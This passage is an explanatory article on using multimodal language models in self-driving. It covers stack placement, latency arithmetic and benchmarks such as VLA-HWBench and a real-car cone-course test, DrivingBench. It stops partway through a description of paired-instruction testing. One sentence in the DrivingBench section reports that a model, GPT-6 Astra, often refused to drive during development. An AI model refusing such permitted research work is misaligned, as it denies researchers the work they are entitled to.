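# Using multimodal large language models to write driving policies offline: latency, the language-to-control gap and the verification of generated code

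## How a self-driving car decides, and where a language model can be placed

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), also called a vision-language model in the driving literature, is a generative model that takes images or video as well as text. Such models can describe an unusual traffic scene and reason about what may happen next, and since about 2023 researchers have looked for ways to use that ability in self-driving cars. Some run the model in the car, while others use offline generation, in which the model writes a planner, a set of rules, a reward function or training labels before the car goes on the road. A fast program or a small neural network then drives without the MLLM.

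A self-driving car is controlled by a policy, a function from what the car observes to what it does next. Many policies are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, but a code policy is a readable program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an early example from robotics called Code as Policies, a 2023 system in which a language model wrote Python programs that combined ready-made robot movements with conditional rules.

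### The driving stack

Most self-driving software is a chain of programs, called the driving stack, in which each program works on the output of the one before. One example is Autoware, an open-source stack widely used in research and on real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) divides Autoware into perception, planning, control and the vehicle itself.

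Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and orientations. A localization module works out where the car is. The software platforms Autoware and Baidu's Apollo both do this by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors and lidar, according to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025). Prediction then estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds.

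*A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the classic scheme, which divides planning into three levels. Route planning picks the roads, behaviour planning makes decisions such as overtaking or merging, and motion planning computes the path and speed, which together form a trajectory. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers 10 seconds with a point every 0.1 seconds, and a separate validation step checks it before it goes any further.

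Control converts the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration, and corrects the car when it drifts off the path. For steering, Autoware offers pure pursuit, which follows an arc towards a point further along the path, and model predictive control (MPC). MPC optimises a short sequence of upcoming commands subject to the vehicle's dynamics and limits, applies the first command, and then repeats the process.

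These stages run at different rates. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives 10 updates a second (10 Hz) for object detection, prediction and planning, 50 Hz for localization and 33 Hz for control commands. These values come from a tutorial set-up and are not requirements. Some driver-assistance software runs its last control loop at 100 Hz, and planning research often assumes 20 Hz, or 50 milliseconds per cycle, as in *Beyond Planning* (2026). The time in which a component must produce its output is its control budget. Some newer systems replace several stages with one neural network, and Autoware now lets users swap its rule-based planner for a learned one, but the replacements must still meet a control budget.

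A car can hit an obstacle because it starts braking a fraction of a second too late. For example, a lorry on a motorway might shed part of its load, leaving a stack of timber in the lane 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with more timber loose on the lorry. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 5 metres, or about 0.17 seconds. If it starts one second late, it reaches the timber at roughly 62 km/h.

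The planner in Autoware, a conventional stack, has one module that stops for an obstacle on the path and another that steers around it where the map and traffic allow. These modules need only the object's position and shape. They don't account for the chance that a lorry that has lost one plank may lose another, or for the difference between timber and an empty cardboard box. Researchers hope a large model can supply that kind of knowledge.

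### Tokens and actions

Generative language models process text as tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word, and convert images into comparable units. The model first processes its whole input. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a long explanation takes longer to generate than a short one. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that when a driving model produces its plan only after its reasoning text, the delay grows with the depth of the reasoning.

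A vision-language-action model (VLA) gives a vision-language model an output that a car can use. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (such as images, instructions and the car's own speed), F is the vision-language model, and H converts the model's internal result into an action, a. The action may be a steering and brake command, a series of waypoints, or a meta-action, which is a discrete decision such as "change lane left" that a conventional controller carries out.

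NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a VLA of this type. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it takes the four most recent images from each of four cameras and the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds. It generates reasoning tokens and then a future trajectory.

### Three places for a large model

**Inside the loop.** The car's next action depends on the model's next answer. In the motorway scene, the cameras capture the timber, the model generates something like "debris in lane, load unstable, left lane free", and a trajectory follows. The car continues on its previous trajectory until the new one arrives. The advantage is that the model works on this particular scene, including the loose planks. *RAD-LAD* proposes reducing the delay with a model that can produce a valid trajectory in a single pass at any time and generates reasoning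 tokens only when time permits.

A large model can be placed **beside the control loop**, where it advises a fast planner that does the driving. The standard example is DriveVLM, a 2024 system that *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as pairing a slow model for high-level planning with a fast policy for real-time control. The large model supplies meta-actions and a few coarse waypoints, which the planner refines. If a lorry sheds timber on the motorway, the planner can brake without waiting for the large model, whose advice to stay well back from the lorry comes later.

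When a language model advises a fast planner, its advice can be out of date. *Patronus* (2026) runs Alpamayo in the background of a simulated car and reuses its latest output at every step without checking its age. If that output dates from before the timber fell, it describes an empty lane. A designer must therefore decide how long advice stays valid and which to follow when the planner and the adviser disagree. *RAD-LAD* argues that separating reasoning from planning also rules out real improvisation guided by language.

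A large language model can be used before deployment, weeks or months before the vehicle sets off. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a language model has three roles. The "Planner" receives a text description of the road, the traffic rules and a desired driving style, and writes tactics in plain language, each with conditions and a priority. The "Coder" translates these tactics into a Python function structured as a decision tree, which then drives a simulated car. After a crash, the "Summarizer" receives the recent paths of all the vehicles, judges whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and proposes a correction. The cycle then repeats.

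One of the tactics in ADRD would apply to the timber. If the gap ahead is far below the safe distance and closing fast, the code checks the neighbouring lanes, preferring the left, and changes lane if there is room; otherwise it slows down. Checking these conditions takes a car's computer very little work. But the code can use only the variables it receives. Zeng and colleagues assume clean inputs such as the number of lanes and the positions and speeds of vehicles. However much the language model knows about lorries, a rule about badly secured loads could never fire unless someone first added a detector for them.

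The boundaries between the placements are not sharp. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares a store of rules offline and queries the large model during driving only when no stored rule fits the scene. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) instead uses a scale of how much language remains active while the car drives, from none to full text generation on every camera frame. The paper focuses on driving time because a developer bears the computing expense of training once, while a deployed car bears that of inference (running the model) at every frame.

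Using a language model to write driving code does not always mean using it offline. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which a passenger can say "hurry" and a language model then writes a short program, which an executor runs on the car. The program is a code policy, but the passenger has to wait for it and no engineer has seen it before it runs.

### What an offline model can hand over

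The products of offline generation differ mainly in how much of the model's contribution stays visible once the car is driving.

| Product | What the model might write for the shed load | What runs in the car | Can a person read what runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner code | A function that compares braking distance with the gap and chooses a manoeuvre | That function | Yes |
| Rules or a decision tree | "Object in lane and left lane clear: change left; otherwise brake" | Those rules | Yes |
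| Controller parameters | More weight on distance from obstacles, less on comfort | An existing controller with new settings | The numbers, yes; their effect emerges only through the controller's calculation |
| Reward function | A penalty for passing close to debris | A network trained to score well | No, only the formula behind its training |
| Training labels | "Slow down, timber ahead", attached to recorded images | A network trained on the labels | No, only the labels |

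A language model can also set a controller's parameters. An MPC controller balances aims such as keeping to the lane and avoiding harsh braking by weighting them in a cost function. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a language model the current weights, a description of the scenario and sometimes a user's request, and has it choose a new whole number from 0 to 10 for each weight. The model doesn't change the engineers' vehicle equations or optimiser, which limits the errors it can introduce, but poorly chosen weights can still make a car follow too closely.

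Reward functions and labels instead shape the weights of a neural network. A reward function scores driving behaviour, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise its score. Cui and colleagues cite Plan-R1 (2025), which trains a planner in this way on rewards that a language model helped to shape. For labels, Hu and colleagues describe VLM-AD, in which a vision-language model writes explanations and behaviour labels for driving scenes and a smaller driving network learns to match them. Neither the large model nor any text that an engineer could correct is present when the car drives. If the finished network swerves at cardboard boxes, engineers have to change the data or the reward and train it again. With a decision tree, as Zeng and colleagues point out, an expert can find the faulty branch and edit it. This would be harder with a very long tree.

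### Why take the model out of the loop

Researchers usually give two reasons, which *ASSCG* (2026) combines in the phrase "expressivity-latency mismatch". Latency is the delay between a question and its answer. Cui and colleagues, writing about REINS, compare queries that take seconds with a budget of 50 milliseconds. Latency depends on the model and the hardware, and it is a weaker reason than it used to be. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that answers in about a tenth of a second on a powerful graphics processor.

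Even if answers were instant, there would still be a language-to-control gap between the correct descriptions of a scene that a model can produce and the exact, feasible, well-timed commands that the car needs. "Keep a safe distance" is sound advice, but REINS has to translate it into measurable quantities before a planner can use it, such as time headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed) and time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). The same advice can require different commands even when the distance is the same. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 25 metres behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s, the headway is 1 second and the time to collision is 5 seconds. In a queue where both vehicles move at 5 m/s, the same 25 metres gives a headway of 5 seconds and no predicted collision, because the gap is not closing.

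Small errors in steering matter even more. In the simplified vehicle model that Ishii uses, the car's heading changes at a rate of (v/L) tan δ, where v is speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle of the front wheels. With L = 2.8 metres and v = 30 m/s, a single degree of δ produces a sideways acceleration of about 5.6 m/s², more than half the acceleration of gravity. Tyre slip would reduce that somewhat in a real car, but "steer gently left" could still describe anything from a comfortable lane change to a loss of control. Hu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in models that express actions as text, where the mismatch between discrete tokens and continuous control can limit precision and occasionally produce unstable trajectories.

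Offline generation removes the large model's delay from driving, but the gap between language and control still has to be bridged beforehand. A person or program must turn "safe distance" into a threshold, and a wrong threshold is then built into every car that runs the software. Cui and colleagues also object that a planner which discards the model cannot adapt to situations its designers did not anticipate. If timber falls off the lorry in a way no rule covers, the car has no large model on board to work out a response.

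In exchange, engineers can and must examine the code before it drives. They need a specification that states precisely what the code must and must not do, and a way to look for violations, such as review, testing, simulation or, for suitable code, mathematical proof.

The meaning of a policy's score depends on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recording. If the human driver in the recording braked for the timber and the policy also outputs "brake", the policy scores well. The next image shows the result of the human's braking, whatever the policy did. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next, so if it brakes half a second late, the timber is closer in the next frame. *DrivingBench* (2026) notes that driving evaluations of language models have mostly been open-loop questions about recorded scenes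 or closed-loop driving in simulators. A good score on the questions is evidence of a model's understanding of traffic, but it is only weak evidence that code from the same model would stop the car in 80 metres.

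## Timing measurements: how long large models take to answer

The delay between an event on the road and the car's response is a sum of several smaller delays:

total delay = sensing + reading the input + (number of output tokens × time per token) + actuation

Sensing is the time a camera needs to capture and deliver an image. Reading the input, or prefill, is the model's pass over the images and instructions before it generates anything. Actuation is the time the brakes or steering take to respond to a command. If the model runs on a remote server, the network round trip adds to the delay. Most published timings start with an image already in the computer's memory and end with a finished action or trajectory, so the car's full delay is somewhat longer than the published figure.

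For long answers, the third term dominates. The processor must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token it generates, so the time per token is roughly the size of the weights in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, has a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second, according to *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes, so each token takes 14/273 seconds, or about 51 milliseconds, and an answer of 100 tokens takes about 5 seconds.

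A faster processor would hardly help, because arithmetic takes only about 0.05 of the 51 milliseconds per token. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and the Jetson can perform up to 258 trillion operations a second. The processor spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. Reducing the weights to 4 bits each would cut the time to about 13 milliseconds per token, or 1.3 seconds per 100 tokens. Prefill also takes less time than its length suggests, because the model processes the input tokens together and can use each fetched weight for all of them.

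By this estimate, VLA-0, a robot-control model with 3.75 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, should need about 27 milliseconds per token on the Jetson. This agrees well with the 6.24 seconds that Xu and colleagues measured for 208 tokens, or 30 milliseconds per token.

A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres every second, so it covers about 5 metres during a delay of 0.175 seconds, 69 metres during one of 2.5 seconds and 142 metres during the 5-second answer. A remote server with faster memory can shorten the time per token, but it adds network delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang et al., 2026) models this trade-off mathematically, comparing a VLA run on the device, on a nearby server and in the cloud.

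### Why the slowest answer matters most

Suppose a planner answers in 0.1 seconds 99 times out of 100 and takes 2.5 seconds the hundredth time. Its average is 0.124 seconds, but if it runs continuously, a 2.5-second gap occurs about every 12 seconds of driving, and the car travels 69 metres during each one. A control budget therefore applies to every cycle, and a component that can exceed it needs a fallback, such as continuing on the previous trajectory.

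Worst-case latency is hard to bound when a model generates text, because the length of the text can depend on the scene. Xu and colleagues timed each of their models on 24 frames from one episode. On the Jetson, latency varied by 10% or less for most models that do a fixed amount of work, and by 12% to 122% for four models whose token count depends on the scene. If a model generates more text about complicated scenes, it will be slowest in the scenes where a quick answer is most valuable.

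Running a model remotely adds further variation in response time. In *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o took 7.1 ± 2.8 seconds to answer a question about a camera image.

Reaction time also depends on when an event occurs in the model's cycle. If the model starts on a new image only after finishing the last, it can't respond to an event just after an image was taken until it has finished the current calculation and completed another. The reaction can therefore take nearly twice the model's stated delay. A stated delay of 0.175 seconds becomes up to 0.35 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

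### The first systems

Early designs were built around a slow language model. In *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 made a strategic decision every few seconds in simulated traffic, and a model predictive controller drove the car between decisions.

The LLM4AD experiments measured similar delays in a real car, a 2019 Lexus. GPT-4 received the passenger's request over a 4G mobile connection and returned code that changed settings such as the target speed. Cui and colleagues measured a network delay of around 300 milliseconds (range 200 to 400). It typically took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds from sending the request to receiving the code, so the network accounted for between a sixth and a quarter of the total. They judged this delay acceptable for requests such as "drive more conservatively" but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking, which the car's ordinary controllers continued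 to handle.

Their second experiment removed the network by running a vision-language model on board. The model, which had 8 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per weight, set the parameters of the steering and speed controllers. It took 1.6 to 2.0 seconds to answer, while GPT-4o, tested for comparison, took 4.8 to 5.8 seconds. Moving the model into the car did not bring the delay below a second, because most of the delay had come from generating the answer.

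Cui and colleagues also report much shorter times for on-board parking tests in their work on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of generating them in order. Selecting a parking space took 0.18 seconds, with a 95% success rate, and following a driving instruction took 0.32 seconds, with an 86% success rate. These times are weak evidence about motorway driving, because parking is slow and the outputs are short, but they are an early sign that how a model generates its output can affect response time as much as where it runs.

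### Eighteen models on two small computers

VLA-HWBench, published in October 2026, is the broadest test of that idea. Xu and colleagues ran 18 openly available VLA models on the Jetson and on an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395, two computers small enough to fit in a robot. One model can produce actions in two ways, so they tested 19 configurations. Every model received the same two small camera images, robot state and written instruction. After at least 20 warm-up runs, the researchers timed up to 100 more and took the median, with all optional speed-ups turned off.

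On the Jetson, the fastest configuration took 77 milliseconds and the slowest 6.3 seconds, an 82-fold spread. On the AMD machine, the times ranged from 114 milliseconds to 17.9 seconds, a 157-fold spread. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variance in latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD machine. The number of sequential steps a model must perform explained far more.

| How the model produces actions | Example | Parameters (billions) | Median delay on the Jetson |
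|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching: refine a whole batch of actions in a few steps | GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 | 0.12 s |
| Parallel decoding: output all actions in one pass | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 | 0.25 s |
| Token by token | VLA-0 | 3.8 | 6.3 s |
| Reasoning text first, then actions | DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 | 2.4 s |

OpenVLA-OFT has twice the parameters of VLA-0 but is 25 times as fast. Comparisons between models could reflect other differences in their design. Two other results avoid this problem because each compares two modes of one model with the same weights. MolmoAct2 took 2.3 times as long to generate actions token by token as it did with flow matching. DeepThinkVLA's response time fell from 2.4 seconds to 0.14 seconds when its reasoning text was suppressed, though Xu and colleagues caution that the robot's performance needs to be tested separately in this mode.

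Model size had a weak effect on delay because, in the delay formula, it mainly determines the time per step, while the number of steps ranged from one to more than 200. All 18 models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the result cannot be extended to models many times larger.

A model that "keeps up" by the benchmark's test may still react too slowly to drive a car. The simulated robot executes an action every 50 milliseconds, and a model passes if its delay divided by the number of actions per answer is below that. Ten of the 19 configurations passed on the Jetson. One of them, π0.5, takes 405 milliseconds to answer but delivers 50 actions at a time, enough for 2.5 seconds of movement. In the benchmark's set-up the robot carries out all 50 before it requests more, so it could take almost 3 seconds to react to something new, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel about 80 metres.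 A driving system would have to replan much more often, so the 405-millisecond delay could no longer be spread over 50 actions.

Engineers can reduce such delays considerably without changing the model's design. Xu and colleagues compiled π0.5 into more efficient code, moved it to specialised software and stored its weights at lower precision. Together, these changes cut its delay from 318 to 44 milliseconds, though on a slightly smaller task. GR00T N1.7's delay fell from 119 to 46 milliseconds. Such specialised software existed for only these two of the 18 models, and only on the Jetson. After the speed-up, preparing images and text on the ordinary processor took up the largest share of GR00T's time, having grown from 12% to 39% of the total.

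These changes can alter what the robot does. Two separately compiled copies of π0.5 sometimes produced different commands from the same input, one to open the gripper and the other to close it. Tests of a car's original model therefore do not automatically cover the accelerated one, so engineers have to repeat them on the version that will drive.

None of the 18 models drives a car, and their two small images are much less input than a self-driving system gets from its seven or so cameras. The absolute times therefore don't apply to driving, but the effect of sequential steps should, since driving models use the same methods to produce trajectories.

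### Driving models that run in the car

NVIDIA's post *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) is the best counterexample to the claim that large models are too slow for driving. It introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a VLA built on a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model, which reportedly takes 160–190 milliseconds to go from pixels to trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars. The figure comes from a summary at the top of the post that NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, and NVIDIA is the vendor of both the model and the chip.

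Two design choices keep the number of sequential steps low. A separate diffusion component produces the trajectory, so the model does not have to write waypoints as text. The model also generates reasoning text only when the scene requires it, which saves tokens in routine driving. These savings matter because the delay formula gives about 15 milliseconds per token for a model of this size at 2 bytes per weight and the Jetson's bandwidth, so 190 milliseconds would leave room for about a dozen tokens even if nothing else took any time. Lower precision and faster decoding allow more tokens, but a paragraph of reasoning for every frame would still be hard to fit in.

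A delay of 160–190 milliseconds exceeds a 50-millisecond control budget, but a conventional controller can keep following the previous trajectory while it waits. For comparison, Cui and colleagues treated a time to collision above 1.5 seconds as enough for a human driver to take over and brake. In the motorway example, the car had about 0.17 seconds to start braking for the timber, and Alpamayo 2 Edge would use all of that time. That case is extreme, and a human driver would start braking much later still.

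XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, says that it can run its second-generation VLA in real time on an older NVIDIA chip, Orin-X. *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026) reports that a conventional vision-language model with billions of parameters takes several seconds per run on that chip. To reduce the computation needed to process the input, XPENG's system, TuringPAI, condenses the images from seven cameras and from earlier moments before they reach the language model, keeping details such as traffic lights and pedestrians and discarding most of the sky. XPENG also rewrote the software that runs the model, and reports a gain of up to 40-fold from the joint optimisation. The company gives no delay in milliseconds, so readers cannot calculate how far a car would travel while the model runs.

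A third line of work speeds up token generation. WAM-Diff2, from Fudan University and the company Yinwang, converts a driving model that generates tokens in order into a diffusion model that works on blocks of 32 at once. Sina's *解码提速15.1倍、多任务性能不降* (2026), citing the developers' figures, reports that the conversion cut the time per token from 22.7 to 8.1 milliseconds. Software tuned to the new design reduced it to 4.6 and then 1.5 milliseconds, a 15-fold speedup overall. Planning scores changed by no more than half a percentage point.

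Switching directly to large blocks lowered the model's score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark based on recorded driving, from 88.1 to 84.1. The developers avoided this drop by enlarging the blocks in stages, from 1 token to 4, 8, 16 and 32. The model decoded quickly but drove unreliably, succeeding on just under half of the routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator.

### Designs that hide the delay

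The simplest way to keep a slow large model from delaying the rest of the car is to store its last instruction. Dong and colleagues did this with a small radio-controlled car carrying a smartphone. A large model processed a camera image and output "left", "middle" or "right", which took between 5.9 and 7.8 seconds on average, depending on the model. Meanwhile, a small network on the phone used the latest image and the most recent instruction to produce steering and throttle commands within milliseconds.

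The small network had been trained only on a corridor with a single traffic cone. With instructions from a large model, it performed better on a zigzag of cones and bins. But even at walking pace, about 1.4 metres a second, the car would travel some 10 metres between instructions, which is tolerable only when the obstacles are stationary.

*ASSCG* builds on AsyncDriver, which pairs a fast planner with a 13-billion-parameter language model. It adds a small network, called a gate, that decides at every frame whether to query the language model, reuse its last advice or ignore that advice. The gate's inputs are a summary of the scene, its similarity to the stored advice and the time since the last query. The gate first learned to imitate whichever fixed query schedule scored best in simulated driving, with schedules ranging from a query at every frame to none at all. Reinforcement learning then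 refined its choices, with a small penalty for each query.

They tested three versions on difficult scenes in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator:

| When the planner queries the language model | Driving score | Average delay per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 s |
| Every fifth frame | 64.27 | 0.32 s |
| When the gate decides | 67.28 | 0.32 s |

The gate queried the model on about 19% of frames, nearly as often as the fixed schedule, so most of its advantage came from better timing and from ignoring bad advice. In one straight-road scene, the version that queried at every frame had a collision, while the gated version queried three times and avoided it. Removing the option to ignore advice lowered the score to 66.71. The best fixed schedule differed between types of scene, and for one type it was never to query, so more frequent reasoning can make driving worse even when it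 adds no delay.

The average delay doesn't show how long the slowest frames take. If a query at every frame gives an average of 0.80 seconds and a query at every fifth frame gives 0.32, then a frame without a query takes about 0.2 seconds and one with a query still takes about 0.8. The gate makes long delays less frequent but doesn't shorten them. In a car, the fast planner would need to keep running during a query and receive the advice some frames later. A score obtained with advice that arrives within the same frame would not measure the effect of that lag. The slowest measured time for the gate itself was 0.02 seconds, at the end of a long scene, compared with 0.06 for an alternative design.

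*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) attaches a very small, removable language model, with 135 million parameters, to a conventional driving network. The language model generates a comment on what the car should do and why, and the planner receives the internal numbers behind that comment. During training, a small substitute module learns to predict those numbers directly from the network's view of the road. The planner can then use either the language model or the substitute while driving, without retraining.

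On a Jetson AGX Orin, which is older and slower than the Thor, the system took 35 milliseconds per frame without the language model and 172 with it. Only the first fits within a 50-millisecond budget. The Bench2Drive driving scores in these runs were almost identical, at 96.07 out of 100 without the language model and 96.03 with it.

Using the language model on every second frame gave the best score, an average of 97.03 over three runs, compared with 95.97 without it. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call the gain indicative, because they chose that rate on the same benchmark. The gain was concentrated in situations that require negotiation, such as left turns across oncoming traffic, where the score rose from 84.5 to 96.9 on 15 routes. The average time again understates the delay. Frame times alternate between 35 and 172 milliseconds, which averages about 104, but if the planner waits for the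 language model, every second frame still takes 172.

In DRIFT, teaching the network to answer questions about driving scenes before it learned to drive raised its score from 95.45 to 95.94, with no language model running in the car. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. This suggests that a fast network can retain some of the benefit of language after the language model is removed, which is relevant to offline use.

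### What remains of the latency argument

VLAs of a few billion parameters can now answer quickly enough to plan a car's path, provided that they produce trajectories in a few steps and generate little or no text. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that large models were too slow for this. Alpamayo 2 Edge is a clear example of the change, and DRIFT keeps some language reasoning while still having a 35-millisecond planner available.

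The argument still applies to frontier-size models. At 2 bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model occupy 140 gigabytes, more than the Jetson Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to 4 bits each, they would fit, but each token would take about 128 milliseconds and a 100-token answer almost 13 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 350 metres. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which shortens the time accordingly, but all the weights must still fit in memory. A remote server avoids that limit but makes the car dependent on a connection, and in a tunnel without coverage the delay has no upper bound.

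It also applies to long reasoning by models of any size. At WAM-Diff2's 1.5 milliseconds per token, a chain of 1,000 tokens takes 1.5 seconds, during which the car travels about 42 metres. At its starting speed of 22.7 milliseconds per token, the same chain would take almost 23 seconds.

These delays hardly matter before deployment. At 51 milliseconds per token, a model needs less than nine minutes to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a rule for cargo that has fallen onto the road, and an engineer can wait that long or run it again with a larger model. Offline generation lets a car use the results of reasoning that it could not carry out on the road. Where a small VLA would reason just as well, speed alone does not justify generated code, and other advantages are needed, such as a readable program that engineers can inspect and test.

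## Tests of turning language into steering and speed

A fast answer helps only if the car can act on it. Suppose a model receives an image of a bend lined with cones and answers "turn right here". The car makes the turn only if the system gets four things right:

- **Geometry**: how many metres ahead the bend begins and how tightly it curves, which the model has to estimate from an image.
- **Dynamics**: how sharply this car can turn at this speed, and how long its steering takes to respond.
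- **Timing**: how far the car has moved since the camera took the image.
- **Consistency**: whether the command matches the words, which may be the model's own or a passenger's.

These are the four parts of the language-to-control gap.

### Four models on a cone course

*DrivingBench*, published in September 2026, tests all four parts in a real car. Four general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, took turns controlling a 2022 Toyota Corolla in an empty car park. They probably had little training on driving. A small computer on the windscreen sent them camera images and passed their commands to the car through openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Each command gave a direction, a percentage of the maximum steering angle, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car kept moving while the model worked out its next command.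 A new command replaced the old one, and if none arrived in time, the car braked.

The course was 127 metres long, with one left turn, two right turns and a finishing box of blue cones. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, and after each failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong. A safety driver braked whenever the car left the course or was about to hit something, which ended the attempt.

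| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time to a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra had often refused to drive during development. It reached the finishing box 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, whereas a person would need well under a minute.

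Even Astra, the quickest model, worked from outdated images. At walking pace, the car typically drove about 4 metres, a little less than its own length, between the capture of the last image Astra had received and the moment its next command took effect.

Fable's car spent most of its time standing still, because each command ran out long before the next one arrived. This kept old images accurate. Fable once acted on a picture 55 seconds old, when the car had moved only 2.1 metres since it was taken. But standing still also slowed the steering, because Openpilot doesn't turn the wheel until the car is rolling. A steering change took about 4.0 seconds to take effect from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds on the move.

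Slow answers don't explain most of the failures. Sol was almost as quick as Astra but never got past the first corner. Eight of the eleven attempts ended there, mainly because the models misjudged which side of a diagonal row of cones the lane was on. Sol assumed that a cone's colour showed whether it marked the left or right edge, which was not true on this course. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* found a similar weakness in 12 vision-language models, which often gave plausible answers about driving scenes using general knowledge or cues in the text rather than the image.

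The two failed attempts that got furthest along the course ended at the same right turn. On its first attempt, Astra sped up too early and commanded full steering too late. On its third, Fable commanded only 30% steering, 20 seconds after its last image. Neither left enough room for a car with a turning radius of about 16 metres. The car's imprecise response to commands was also partly responsible. Sol once commanded 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s.

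The models' reflections were mostly accurate, but only two of the four drove much better afterwards. Sol wrote that it would ignore cone colours, then sent two commands to go straight and ended up in the same place as before. Grok planned to send each command while the previous one was still running, but on its next attempt every follow-up command came too late. Astra proposed driving at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s near bends and did so. It also requested 33 observations, up from 13, and finished the course.

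The results are weak evidence of how the models rank. Each model had only one independent trial, since its attempts shared a conversation, and the models ran in different agent programs, each with its own delays. The scores also depended on how far the car could be from the centreline and still have its progress counted. The limit was 4 metres, and with a limit of 3 metres Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. The results do show that a general-purpose model can complete such a course, and the recordings show in detail how the others went wrong.

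### From waypoints to steering percentages

In early versions of the *DrivingBench* interface, a model submitted a path as waypoints in metres, points in the camera image or a chain of curves. A later version took a series of target curvatures (curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a radius of 16 metres is a curvature of about 0.06 per metre). The researchers abandoned both approaches for three main reasons.

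Models could not estimate curvature or distance in metres from an image accurately enough to use them as commands. A steering percentage is no easier to estimate from an image, but the car reports its actual steering on the same scale, so a model can command 60%, detect that the wheel has reached only 20%, and adjust.

Paths also hid the delay from the model. A path starts from where the car was when the camera took the picture, but the car has moved by the time the path arrives. In one test, the car moved 2.4 metres during planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. Shifting the path to the car's new position stopped such rejections but hid the delay even more.

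The model had to generate another full answer each time a command was rejected. The final version reduces excessive steering requests to what the car can do and rejects only speeds above the limit.

The researchers drew these lessons from development and ran no controlled comparison of the interfaces. Still, the lessons suggest a general way to narrow the language-to-control gap, which is to let the model see the effect of each command and correct the next one. The model then needs less exact knowledge of geometry and dynamics, but it must answer often and quickly.

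### Do driving models do what passengers ask?

The only evidence on consistency from *DrivingBench* is a few remarks in four conversations. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency systematically, using vision-language-action models trained to drive. Its concern was that a car can appear to obey an instruction when it would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a model that always turns left at a junction will pass any test that asks for a left turn.

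They therefore tested instructions in pairs. Both runs start from the same simulated scene, with the same traffic and random seed, but follow different instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight". Before each pair entered the benchmark, a program with access to hidden information about the scene completed each manoeuvre three times, showing that both were possible. Software checks the path the car drove, for example whether it left the junction by the requested exit.

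With s₀ and s₁ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure on the two instructions, the main measures are:

individual success (SISR) = average of (s₀ + s₁)/2

paired success (CFPS) = average of s₀ × s₁

The car that always turns left scores 50% on individual success and 0% on paired success. The two scores differ by half the share of pairs in which the car succeeded on exactly one instruction.

The main test used 64 pairs in the CARLA simulator, each in three wordings, for 384 runs per system. A smaller test used 30 pairs in simulations reconstructed from recordings of real roads. The driving score in the table measures progress along a reference path.

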